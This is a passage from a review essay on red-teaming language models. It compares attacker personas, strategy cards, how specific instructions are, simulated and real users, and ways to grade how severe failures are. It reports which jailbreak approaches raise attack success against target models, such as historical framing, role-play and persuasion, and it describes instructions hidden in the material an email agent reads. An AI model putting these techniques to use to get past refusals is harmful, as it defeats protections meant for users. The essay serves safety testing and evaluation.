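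The researchers also tested personas and strategy cards separately with two of the attackers. Cards alone raised Llama's success rate by 34.7 percentage points, to about 92%, and Granite 3.3 8B's by 7.3 points, to 96%. Adding personas to the cards raised the rate by only about five more points for Llama and three for Granite. This supports the suspicion that the methods listed in the strategist's description accounted for much of the improvement in *PersonaTeaming*.

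Personas without cards mainly increased the number of working prompts, by 1.42 per goal for Llama and 0.42 for Granite. But running six searches could increase that number even without personas, because searches that finish in the same round can each contribute a working prompt. The experiment didn't include six searches without personas, so it can't separate the two effects.

PCAP's success rates can't show whether more personas would find more failures. With only three personas, Llama, Mixtral and the smaller Granite already achieved about 95% of the goals, which left little room for improvement.

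### Broad and narrow instructions

Red-teamers can also make an instruction more specific without adding a persona. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 ways in which instructions vary, including how precisely they name a risk, how long they are, and whether they give examples or define harm. The instructions range from a single line for an attacker that has already been trained to more than 500 words.

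The researchers then took the instructions from five human red-teaming exercises, run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They used instructions written for humans because instructions for AI attackers are tied so closely to particular software that it is hard to change one feature at a time. A language model rewrote each of the five texts for three kinds of harm at three levels of specificity, producing 45 instruction sets. For physical harm, the low level named only physical harm, the medium level named loss of life, and the high level added an emphasis on making one particular poison.

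One small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with PAIR. The researchers sent them to five targets, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced valid results.

| Kind of harm | Low specificity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| Physical | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.125 |
| Psychological | 0.207 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| All | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.173 |

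Overall, success was highest with the broadest instructions (the low level) and lowest at the medium level. It rose again with the narrowest instructions (the high level) only because of psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell as instructions became narrower. On the largest target, GLM-5.2, success on physical harm went from 0.139 at the low level to 0.051 at the medium level and 0.053 at the high level. Feffer and colleagues think naming a severe danger triggers a well-guarded model's refusals, while a vaguer attack avoids them.

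The overall differences are about two percentage points, and they come from fewer independent observations than there were attacks. Each level of specificity had only 15 instruction sets, so odd wording in a few of them would affect thousands of attacks. Each kind of harm also had only one high-level example, and success on physical harm might have been higher if the researchers had chosen a less notorious danger than a poison. However, they found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model, first as the attacker and then as a target.

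For a pharmacy, the low level would resemble "look for harm to health", the medium level "look for unsafe doses" and the high level "look for unsafe doses of paracetamol for toddlers". The last instruction might succeed less often but still be worth giving if the pharmacy most needs to check toddlers' doses. Even the low level is not free exploration, because it specifies a kind of harm.

Success varied more with other features of the instructions. It was higher with worked examples (0.217) than without them (0.144), but lower with definitions of harm (0.151) than without them (0.187). The researchers suggest that an attacker can imitate an example, while a definition draws a boundary that may prompt a refusal. Short and long instructions (0.180 and 0.192) did better than medium ones (0.149).

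These differences are weaker evidence than the results on specificity because the researchers observed the features instead of assigning them. There were only five texts, and any text with examples kept them in all nine of its versions, so another difference between the texts could explain the gap. An attacker that imitates examples may also produce less variety, as people did in the experiments on toys and imaginary creatures.

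The study doesn't test personas. "Role" is one of the 13 features, but it refers to a red-teamer's job of writing prompts, judging responses or reporting results. The researchers held both this role and the attacker's expertise fixed. Their results are still relevant to comparing personas, because a persona makes an instruction longer, may include examples and often suggests a particular harm. Any of these could change the success rate, even if the attacker doesn't imagine being someone else.

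The kind of harm had a large effect on the odds of success. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted those odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

### Did the attackers find more distinct failures?

None of these studies counted distinct failure modes, but some of their results offer clues. In the GPT-4o test, RainbowPlus ran for 200 rounds of ten attacks each. Deng and colleagues reported both the success rate and the share of rounds with at least one success. That share is lower when an attacker's successes are concentrated in a few rounds.

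| Personas added to RainbowPlus | Successful attacks out of 2,000 | Rounds with a success out of 200 | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 88 | 0.61 |
| Generated ordinary users | 300 | 92 | 0.67 |
| Generated experts | 460 | 94 | 0.62 |
| Historical revisionist | 560 | 156 | 0.51 |

Generated expert personas more than doubled the number of successful attacks but succeeded in only six more rounds, so most of the extra successes must have come in rounds that already had a successful attack. The historical revisionist persona succeeded in far more rounds, although its prompts had the lowest diversity score in the table. Selecting personas by wording diversity would therefore have excluded the one whose successes were spread across the most rounds.

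Even so, the revisionist may have found very few failure modes. Deng and colleagues listed the words that most distinguished successful prompts from unsuccessful ones. These included "historical figures", "era" and "prohibition" for plain RainbowPlus, and "1920s" and "great depression" for the stay-at-home mother. Setting a request in the past evidently worked well against these models with or without a persona, and the revisionist does this with every request. If the models answer questions about the past that they would refuse about the present, hundreds of the persona's successes may share one cause, and developers might stop most of them with one fix.

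The researchers also tried to measure how varied the causes of failure were. For each successful prompt, they found the most similar unsuccessful one and subtracted its embedding, which should isolate what made the target fail. The average variation among these differences was 0.923 for plain RainbowPlus, 0.935 with generated experts and 0.980 with generated ordinary users.

This is a clever idea, but chance can distort the results. A target model may refuse a question about a grandmother's tablets and answer the same question about a grandfather's only because its responses are partly random. The measure would then attribute the difference to the change of grandparent, and a collection of such accidental differences would look very diverse.

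Morasso and colleagues sorted working prompts by strategy instead. The plain search relied heavily on asking the target to play a character. With PCAP, that strategy typically accounted for 30–50% of working prompts, and the rest included historical settings, persuasion and imagined environments. This is better evidence of variety than a diversity score. But the researchers had supplied cards describing those strategies, so the personas may explain little of the variety.

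The six characters also produced many similar prompts. A filter for near-duplicates removed 35–44% of the candidates in each round. With the filter, Llama's success rate fell only from 97.3% to 94.6%, but Granite 3.3 8B's fell from 98.7% to 87.3%, so some of the near-duplicates were useful.

The companion paper comes closest to testing whether one fix stops many attacks. Morasso and colleagues trained three models to refuse, using 300 successful prompts from PCAP, and then attacked them again. In one test, a Granite attacker's success rate against the retrained Granite model fell from 100% to 33.7%. The same training barely reduced the success rate against Llama 3.1 8B. The attacks may have had fewer causes in Granite, or Granite may have learned more from the training.

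Researchers could make this a direct comparison by training one copy of a model on attacks from a search with personas and another on the same number of attacks from a plain search without them. They would then test each copy on the other's attacks. If the copy trained on persona attacks also resisted the plain ones, but many persona attacks still worked on the copy trained on plain attacks, the personas would probably have found failures that the plain search missed.

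## Can an assigned perspective replace someone who holds it?

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that automated personas only approximate the perspectives of real people. A pharmacy that wants to know how its AI assistant treats elderly customers could tell a tester to imagine being 80 and confused by a new prescription. It could also have several people act out a situation, with one playing the customer, another her son and a third the pharmacist on duty. Or it could ask an 80-year-old customer to use the assistant. Psychologists and forecasters have compared imagined, acted and real perspectives, though mostly for purposes other than red-teaming.

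### Thinking about a role and acting it out

People trying to predict an opponent's decisions often hear that they should put themselves in the opponent's shoes. In *Role Thinking*, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested this advice on nine conflicts by comparing people's forecasts with what the parties decided. The forecasters, who had to think about how each party would see the situation, were 27 naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 103 novices, who were second-year students of organisational behaviour. Other novices formed groups, took the parties' roles and interacted until they reached a decision.

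| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Experts thinking about the roles | 31% |
| Novices thinking about the roles | 33% |
| Novices acting out the roles in groups | 60% |

Each group that only thought about the roles made just over a hundred forecasts, so its small advantage over guessing could easily be luck. Earlier experiments on five conflicts, described in Knowledge at Wharton, had similar results. People without help were right 27% of the time, a group of 21 game theorists 28%, and students who acted out the roles 61%.

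This is probably because the parties in a conflict react to each other, and one person can't easily predict all those reactions. Someone playing a role only has to respond to what the others have just done. Groups also pool several people's judgement, but pooling forecasts that are barely better than guesses is unlikely to raise their accuracy to 60%.

A tester who plays a fraudster in a live chat gets some of this benefit, because the assistant answers back. A tester who writes fifty fraudulent requests in advance is only thinking about the role. Having an AI model rewrite prompts to suit a persona has the same limitation. The pharmacy could go further by having people act out a fraud that involves a doctor's receptionist and a delivery driver as well as the assistant. The fraudster might learn something from the receptionist that makes a later request to the assistant more convincing.

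The forecasting experiments suggest that the actors needn't be the real people, though the groups in *Role Thinking* were still wrong 40% of the time. Armstrong's *Role Playing* (2001) recommends choosing role players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent, but the little evidence available suggests that casting isn't critical. The experiments don't show that acting would produce more attacks, because the forecasters had to predict a decision rather than invent one.

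### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal. The Catholic Church created the position in 1587 to challenge candidates for sainthood, according to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The Church abolished the traditional position in 1983, and when it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against her. Hitchens had already called her a fraud, so he was arguing a view he held.

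The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether assigned critics affect a group the same way sincere ones do. According to the Spirituality & Health article, participants in the first experiment sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Everyone favoured a low sum. The messages they received came from a script, in which one member sometimes argued for a much higher sum. Some participants were told that this was the member's true opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

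The arguments were identical, but participants who faced a sincere dissenter came up with more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more thoughts defending their original view.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned argument, one known to disagree with it, and one whose own view was unknown. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the devil's advocates did. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed the argument, so merely assigning the role seems to have removed the benefit.

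Assigned criticism can still be better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk draw the same conclusion from past research and extend it to a related technique in which the critic also proposes an alternative. These results are compatible with Nemeth's because assigned criticism is being compared with unchallenged advice, not with sincere dissent.

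Nobody seems to have repeated the 2001 experiment exactly, but two later studies compared real and assigned disagreement in groups of three. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) studied 201 employees and managers, and found that groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups that used a devil's advocate. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found that the tendency to keep putting money into a failing choice was weaker in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. An assigned role may therefore work better alongside real disagreement than in place of it, perhaps because it makes objecting more acceptable.

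All these experiments measured how a critic affected other people. A target model usually can't tell whether the person asking about tablets is sincere, so Nemeth's results give little reason to expect role-played attacks to fail. The scripts also kept sincere dissenters from using what may be their greatest advantage in red-teaming, knowing to ask things an actor wouldn't think of.

The results are more relevant after testing, when engineers decide which reports to take seriously. They may more easily dismiss a complaint from a tester who played a worried parent than the same complaint from a parent. The Spirituality & Health article similarly argues that red teams that compete to defeat one another often lack authenticity. Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie have proposed such teams as a stronger form of devil's advocacy.

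### What users and experts find

In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo previews often kept a white person's face and cut out a Black person's, and they tested this by posting pairs of faces. Twitter said it had found no racial bias when it tested the cropping program before launch, but its later analysis found a small bias in favour of white people, and it stopped cropping most photos automatically. The users had no assigned roles, but there were millions of them, so their success doesn't show that any one user would find more than a professional tester.

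Domain experts can also recognise failures that developers might accept. If the pharmacy's assistant suggests crushing a slow-release tablet to make it easier to swallow, a tester playing an elderly customer may find the advice helpful, but a pharmacist knows that crushing the tablet can release the whole dose at once. The exercise in which clinicians and technical professionals tested ChatGPT can't show how often clinicians catch failures that others would miss, because it had no matched team without clinical training.

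Professional red-teamers often have to guess what users need. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Few used research on users to decide what counted as harm, and much of the testing took place just before release. One interviewee described trying to take the user's perspective while asking the model questions. When asked whom the testing was meant to protect, different interviewees named people who are easily misled, teenagers, and "only consumers" of one shopping platform.

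The interviewees' average age was 26, and only two were women. The researchers recruited this small sample partly through personal contacts, but a team like it would have to imagine much of the experience of an 80-year-old woman managing six prescriptions. One company had recruited real users to work alongside its red-teamers, but it chose particularly aggressive ones and used them as attackers, so it probably learned little from them about ordinary customers.

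A person's own way of writing can expose failures even when everyone plays the same role. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played assigned roles as customers of an online shop and asked an AI agent to handle their orders. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke Standard American English, but only 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 or over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though there were only 22 African American Vernacular English speakers in that age group.

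The difference between the dialect groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Both groups played the same kinds of customer, so the difference probably came from the participants themselves, such as how they phrased their requests. A tester who speaks Standard American English could therefore miss the problem even after playing every one of those customers.

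### How faithfully do models portray people?

Having an AI model play the customers is much cheaper. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They tended to give all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of complaining. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

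More capable models weren't consistently more realistic. The people in this study were also playing assigned customers, so the study compares how models and people play the same part. Real customers, who would lose money on a cancelled flight, might differ from the models even more.

These differences can give a false picture of where a system fails. Seshadri and colleagues tested the agent with American participants on tasks it had failed in all five attempts with a simulated customer, and it completed 30.8% of them. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Part of each gap is probably due to chance, because five attempts are too few to measure a task's difficulty precisely. The simulations were also less accurate for some groups. Averaged over levels of difficulty, the gap between success with simulated and real customers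 was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Models can also sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, collected answers from 3,200 people, some answering as themselves and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models answered the same questions while playing members of 16 demographic groups. When the models described life in America as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked about immigration in the same role, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

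The models also gave a narrower range of answers than people. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, a hundred from GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Black personas sounded more like real Black people when the researchers gave the model a typical name instead of a label such as "Black man", though this didn't always help.

Those models date from 2023, but later research describes similar problems. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models describing themselves as nonbinary, Hispanic or Middle Eastern people used more words that set the group apart and gave less varied descriptions. Up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions by Hispanic personas weren't in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) found that simulated people with fixed profiles differ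 more between groups, and less within them, than real people do.

Adding detail to a persona may not help much. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, compared eight models' answers with real responses to American opinion surveys. They looked for traces of each trait in the models' mistakes. Suppose a model makes one typical mistake about Black respondents and another about Republicans. If it uses both traits when it simulates Black Republicans, both mistakes should appear. If only the mistake about Republicans appears, race has effectively had no influence on the model's answers.

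For GPT-4o mini, one trait explained the mistakes better than both together in 78.4% of cases. Random variation affects this figure, so the researchers ran the same test on artificial data. One trait came out ahead 40.3% of the time when both traits counted fully, and 84.3% of the time when only one counted. On a scale from 0 (both count) to 1 (only one counts), GPT-4o mini therefore scored:

(78.4 − 40.3) ÷ (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

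With the scale adjusted for each model's random variation, all eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Telling two of the models to combine both identities or to reason step by step didn't help. Real groups' opinions, by contrast, were close to what adding the effects of the two traits would predict. The models were also especially likely to drop race and religion, which had the strongest influence on real people's answers. *SimBench* (2025) likewise found that simulations lost the most accuracy when the group was defined by religious practice, and much less when it was defined by gender or age.

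If the same thing happens in red-teaming, a model assigned an elderly, religious and poor persona may act as though the description included only one of those traits. But writing an attack is different from answering a survey. A model that ignores a persona's religion when choosing "agree" or "disagree" might still mention fasting when it writes a question about medication.

Models can help predict people's behaviour in other ways. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. But predicting how a large group will respond on average doesn't require a model to write as any one member would.

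### Does a persona need to be accurate?

Red-teamers can reply that a persona can expose failures without accurately representing real people. Suppose an AI tester plays a caricature of an old woman who calls a pharmacy's assistant "dearie" and says she forgot yesterday's heart tablet. If the assistant tells her to take two today without checking which medicine it is, the pharmacy has a dangerous failure to fix, even if no customer has ever talked like her. The expert personas in *PersonaTeaming* also raised attack success, though no one showed that they resembled real experts.

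Inaccurate personas can even increase variety. Wang and colleagues gave models three tasks that called for a wide range of answers. One asked what harm an app for renting other people's personalities might cause, which is close to what a red team considers when it plans its tests. On three of the four models, random personas, with details such as a cat named George, usually produced the widest range of answers, ahead of demographic personas. Using no persona tended to produce the narrowest range. However, answers from random personas often repeated the personas' details, which inflated at least one of the measures. The results still suggest that a company looking for variety can often do without demographic labels and avoid some of the stereotypes they bring.

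This reply is convincing only for failures that a persona finds. One bad answer proves that a failure exists, however strange the question was, but even many good answers to a caricature of an elderly customer are poor evidence that real elderly customers are safe. If simulated customers explain everything clearly and never lose patience, the pharmacy won't learn what its assistant does when a customer forgets to mention a second medicine or insists that the last answer was wrong.

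Portraying users accurately also matters less for attackers than for ordinary users. A fraudster can copy any attack that works, so even an unrealistic attack that no fraudster has tried may become a real one. Elderly customers aren't trying to make the assistant fail, so to estimate how often they will come to harm, the pharmacy needs to know what they actually write.

A company that uses customer personas could at least ask customers to check them. Wilson, a researcher who helped audit AI-written personas, similarly told Penn State that developers should validate personas with the communities they are supposed to represent.

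### Writing attacks and recognising harm

Imitating a perspective may be good enough for writing attacks, even if recognising harm takes experience. A tester can easily try many poor guesses, but a harmful answer won't be recorded as a failure if nobody recognises the harm.

STAR provides the most direct support. Members of a demographic group were no more successful than outsiders at attacking the model, but they were more likely to judge that a response contained hate speech. This is moderate evidence at best, because it comes from one exercise and group members could have flagged more responses without judging them more accurately.

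Some evidence suggests that AI models are poor substitutes for people as judges. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 gave customer-service conversations a higher overall rating than the people who had taken part in them, by 18% of the scale. Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, compared 193 people with five open models on stereotypes about 50 groups. The models rated groups such as Black women and transgender women more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. This bias would be worrying in a judge model, although the researchers didn't ask the models to identify harmful responses.

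Other results don't fit the distinction. When Wang and colleagues asked models to judge whether messages were toxic, the personas didn't lean towards outsiders' views, though they had on questions about identity. The researchers attribute this to identity making little difference to the answers in these narrower tasks. They used only three messages, so the result is weak evidence about subtler harms. Imitation also fell short when models had to write. In both customer-service studies, simulated customers behaved differently from people, and the agent's trouble with African American Vernacular English was discovered only because people who spoke it took part.

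Imitation therefore seems adequate when an attack depends on an idea that someone can describe, such as claiming to be a nurse. It is much less reliable when a failure depends on how people naturally write, or on knowledge that the tester lacks. No study has directly tested this version of the distinction, but a pharmacy could do so by having elderly customers and testers who imagine being elderly each write a hundred questions for its assistant. Customers, testers and pharmacists would then judge all the answers, mixed together. If the customers' questions exposed failures that the testers' questions didn't, imagining being elderly would not have been enough to write the questions. If both sets exposed the same failures but only the pharmacists or customers noticed them, the testers could keep writing the questions while pharmacists or customers judged the answers.

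## Do assigned roles find more severe failures?

Once a response is recognised as harmful, someone still has to judge how harmful it is. A plain list of failure modes gives a wrong answer about a pharmacy's opening hours the same weight as advice to double a dose of heart medicine. If assigned roles led testers to fewer but more severe failures, a pharmacy might still prefer them to free exploration.

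### Ways to score severity

A company deciding what to fix first cares about how often a failure will occur as well as its severity, so it may multiply the two:

expected harm = harm each time × number of times

Suppose the pharmacy scores a wasted trip as 1 and a hospital stay as 1,000. Over 100,000 chats, its assistant sends 100 customers to a closed shop and puts one in hospital. The wasted trips do 100 units of harm in total, while the hospital stay does 1,000 despite being a hundred times rarer. Such totals are hard to calculate because someone has to choose the severity scores, and red-teamers rarely know how often a failure will occur outside the test.

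*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) avoids exact numbers by grading an AI agent's actions on an ordered scale of seven levels. At level 0 the agent does nothing harmful, at level 3 it does something irreversible that affects only its user, at level 4 the effect reaches someone else, and at level 5 it gives someone new access or powers. Level 6 is a chain of increasingly serious actions. Such a scale is easy to apply, but it grades the kind of action and ignores how much harm the action could do. For example, sending one customer's newsletter to a stranger would rank above permanently deleting that customer's prescription record.

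People can also rank items directly. In one common method, they compare two items at a time and say which matters more, and a calculation turns their answers into a ranking.

### What a success rate hides

Most red-teaming studies can't show which method finds worse failures. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, of which 66 reported an attack success rate and only 21 reported harm scores. Even when a judge model scores the responses, researchers often count every response that reaches a threshold as a success, regardless of its score. Wan and colleagues had a judge score one set of responses from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more and 1.3% when they counted only 5s, so fewer than three in ten of the responses that scored 3 or more had the top score.

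A high score doesn't always mean severe harm. Wan and colleagues distinguish between fulfilling a request and producing something that could hurt someone. A judge that looks mainly at whether the request was fulfilled may score complete instructions for a prank higher than a partial recipe for a poison.

In their experiment on broad and narrow instructions, Feffer and colleagues counted every response that scored at least 6 out of 10 as a success, and they acknowledge that this combines harms of different severity. For physical harm, the broadest instructions succeeded about 17% more often than the narrowest, which named a poison. The narrowest instructions would still have produced more total harm if their successes were, on average, more severe by over about 17%. Nobody graded the successes for severity, so we can't tell whether they were.

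Owiredu-Ashley's tests show that the two measures can move in opposite directions. The agents handled email, calendars and files, and attackers hid instructions in the material they read. For an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a defence that marks off untrusted text lowered the attacks' success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs that reached level 5 or 6 rose from one to three. Each condition had only 50 runs, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

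Another defence removed the email tool and cut the attack's success rate from 40% to zero. But in one run the agent passed the attacker's content on by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it recorded a successful defence, even though that one run is enough to show that the leak exists.

### Reading the most important parts first

Software engineers have directly tested whether instructions can help reviewers find more severe faults. In usage-based reading, reviewers follow use cases, which are short descriptions of someone using the system for a task, such as an operator logging in. Users, or people who represent them, first rank the use cases by importance. The reviewer traces the top one through the design document, notes any faults, and moves to the next until the list or the time runs out. A pharmacy could rank "parent asks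 for a child's dose" first and "customer checks loyalty points" last.

Thelin and colleagues compared this method with an 18-item checklist. They gave 23 master's students the design of a taxi management system with 38 known faults. Three people had already classified the faults by how important the affected function was to users and how often users used it, so the classes combine severity with likelihood.

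On average, the 11 students who used ranked use cases found 75% more of the most important faults than the 12 who used the checklist (p = 0.036). They also found 28% more of the moderately important faults, while the checklist group found 62.5% more of the least important ones, but chance could explain both differences. Across all faults, the use-case group's advantage was 21%, which wasn't significant (p = 0.10), so a study that counted every fault equally would have missed the difference in the most important ones.

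The test favored the method because importance to users determined both the reading order and the severity classes. Reviewers who start with the most important functions will find more of the faults in them. The technique is meant to do this, but it will help a pharmacy only if the ranking reflects where customers could be harmed.

*A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Andersson and colleagues, 2004) confirmed the result. But *Usage-Based Reading for Inspections of Software Requirements* (Erlansson, Thelin and Höst, 2002) found no such advantage when 29 students reviewed requirements instead of a design. Students with ranked use cases and students with checklists found similar numbers of the most severe defects, and the checklist readers found severe defects faster. The ranking did direct attention, since most students with use cases found no minor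 defects.

Erlansson and colleagues suggest that ten pages of use cases on top of a ten-page document may have overloaded the students, who had no training in the method. Also, many of the worst defects were missing or conflicting requirements, which reviewers may find only by comparing distant parts of a document. A red team may have the same trouble finding a failure that involves several features of an assistant.

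### Putting risk first

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues studied a similar idea in threat modelling by comparing STRIDE, Microsoft's diagram-based method, with an extended version called eSTRIDE. A team using STRIDE goes through the diagram piece by piece, lists the threats and only then decides which ones matter.

With eSTRIDE, the team first lists what needs protecting and rates how important it is to keep each item secret, unaltered and available. The team then follows only the high-priority items through the system. One team examined software updates for trucks. If an update must stay unaltered but needn't be secret, the team can skip threats that would only reveal its contents.

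Fifteen people took part, with two teams at each of two automotive companies. At one, a truck maker, most participants had security training, while those at the other, which develops self-driving systems, were novices.

| Company | Method | Time | High-priority threats | Medium | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker | Risk last | 3 h 50 min | 4 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Truck maker | Risk first | 5 h 10 min | 8 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
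| Self-driving company | Risk last | 7 h | 6 | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| Self-driving company | Risk first | 5 h 45 min | 15 | 10 | 7 | 32 |

Tuma and colleagues report no difference in productivity, which they defined as correct threats found per hour, whatever their priority. But the risk-first teams spent more of their time on high-priority threats and found at least twice as many of them. At the truck maker, the risk-first team found 1.5 high-priority threats an hour, compared with 1.0 for the other team. At the self-driving company, the rates were 2.6 and 0.9.

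They didn't find those threats sooner, though. The truck maker's risk-first team spent 2 hours 20 minutes adding information about risk to its diagram, and found only one high-priority threat on the first day. The risk-last team found most of its four that day, so risk last would have looked better if the company had stopped then.

Four teams are too few to rule out that some worked together better than others. Some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, and the research team assigned the final priorities, although it discussed unclear cases with the companies. At the truck maker, the researchers rejected 13 of the risk-last team's reports because they contained too little information to assess. Some of those reports may have described real threats, including serious ones.

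### When fewer failures count for more

At the self-driving company, the risk-first team found eight fewer threats in total but nine more high-priority ones. Whether it did better depends on how much more a high-priority threat counts than a lower-priority one. The table below assigns points to each threat by priority.

| Points for high, medium and low | Risk last | Risk first |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 32 |
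| 3, 2, 1 | 74 | 72 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 80 | 87 |
| 10, 3, 1 | 138 | 187 |

If high-, medium- and low-priority threats are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, the risk-last team scores (6 × 3) + (22 × 2) + (12 × 1) = 74, and its rival scores 72. If high-priority threats are worth 4 points instead, the rival leads. The medium weight also matters because the risk-last team found 22 medium-priority threats. With weights of 7, 5 and 1, the risk-last team leads again, by 164 to 162.

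With scores of 3, 2 and 1 points, the risk-first team had a lower total than the risk-last team but earned more points per hour (12.5 versus 10.6).

The truck maker's risk-first team wins under any weights that never give a less serious threat more points than a worse one, because it found more high-priority threats (8 to 4), more threats of at least medium priority (9 to 6) and more threats overall (13 to 12). A pharmacy comparing roles with free exploration could first check whether one approach wins under all such weights. If the winner depends on the weights, the pharmacy should use weights chosen before anyone saw the results, and publish the number of failures at each level so that others can try their own.

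### A role or a ranking?

The ranking seems to have produced these gains. Thelin, Runeson and Regnell (2002), in *Usage-Based Reading*, gave 27 students use cases in either ranked or random order. Both groups examined the system through users' tasks, but the group with the ranked order found significantly more of the most critical faults. The truck maker's teams each had a security expert, someone who knew the vehicles and someone who kept the discussion on track, whichever method they used. The self-driving company's teams had no fixed roles, and the risk-first method still produced more high-priority threats. The truck maker's roles were jobs within a meeting, however, so this isn't evidence about attacker personas.

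In perspective-based reading, a reviewer playing a user writes use cases during the review. *Evaluation of usage-based reading* (Thelin, Runeson and colleagues, 2004) found that usage-based readers did better when the use cases were prepared beforehand. Testers who have to work out for themselves what users do may therefore have less time to find serious faults.

An assigned role can still imply which failures to look for first. A tester playing a pharmacist will probably check doses before loyalty points, because pharmacists worry about doses. One playing a fraudster ranks targets by what a fraudster could gain, which may differ from how much they could hurt customers. If the pharmacy cares most about overdoses, it can tell testers that directly, and the instruction will work even for a tester with no role.

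Expertise may matter most for ranking failures by severity. The risk-last teams in Tuma's study rated their own threats, and the researchers agreed with 73% of the ratings at the truck maker but only 32% at the self-driving company. The researchers also lowered half of the novices' ratings. A pharmacy whose testers grade their own discoveries might therefore end up with a long list of supposedly severe failures, and it would do better to have pharmacists grade them.

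### AI studies that grade severity

Few AI red-teaming studies compare severity between methods, and even fewer vary the assigned role. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* compares an automated search with other methods, including three human experts, giving each the same number of queries. The search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, 21 of them "high-severity", while the experts found 12 in total.

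But the high-severity label depends on more than severity. Experts scored each vulnerability from 1 to 10 on four qualities, and the study combined them:

score = 0.4 × severity + 0.2 × breadth + 0.2 × novelty + 0.2 × reproducibility

Vulnerabilities with an overall score of at least 7 counted as high-severity. One with a severity of 5 and 9s for everything else qualifies with a score of 7.4, while one with the maximum severity of 10 and 4s for everything else scores only 6.4. A method that rewards novelty could therefore do well on this measure without finding anything more harmful.

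The closest test of roles comes from mental health research. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent played 30 simulated users. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), with one of six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan. The agent held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and a judge model rated each chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was.

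The role made a large difference. Scores were highest when the agent played a user with psychosis or mania and generally lowest when it played one with OCD, although some aims led to concerning behaviour even with OCD. When the agent played a psychologically healthy adult with the same six aims, scores were significantly lower (p < 0.001), so the aims alone don't explain the results.

This is the best evidence so far that a stakeholder perspective can expose more severe failures. Part of the effect may be that the same reply could deserve a higher severity score depending on who reads it. Encouraging someone to leave their job tonight is much worse if they are manic and haven't slept for days. That is a good reason for a pharmacy to use such a role, since a tester who never mentions a heart condition may not see that an answer is dangerous.

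However, the healthy adult was also an assigned role, and no agent in the study was free to explore. The study's scores measure how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was, so they don't show whether vulnerable users exposed a larger number of distinct failures or the same ones in a more dangerous setting.

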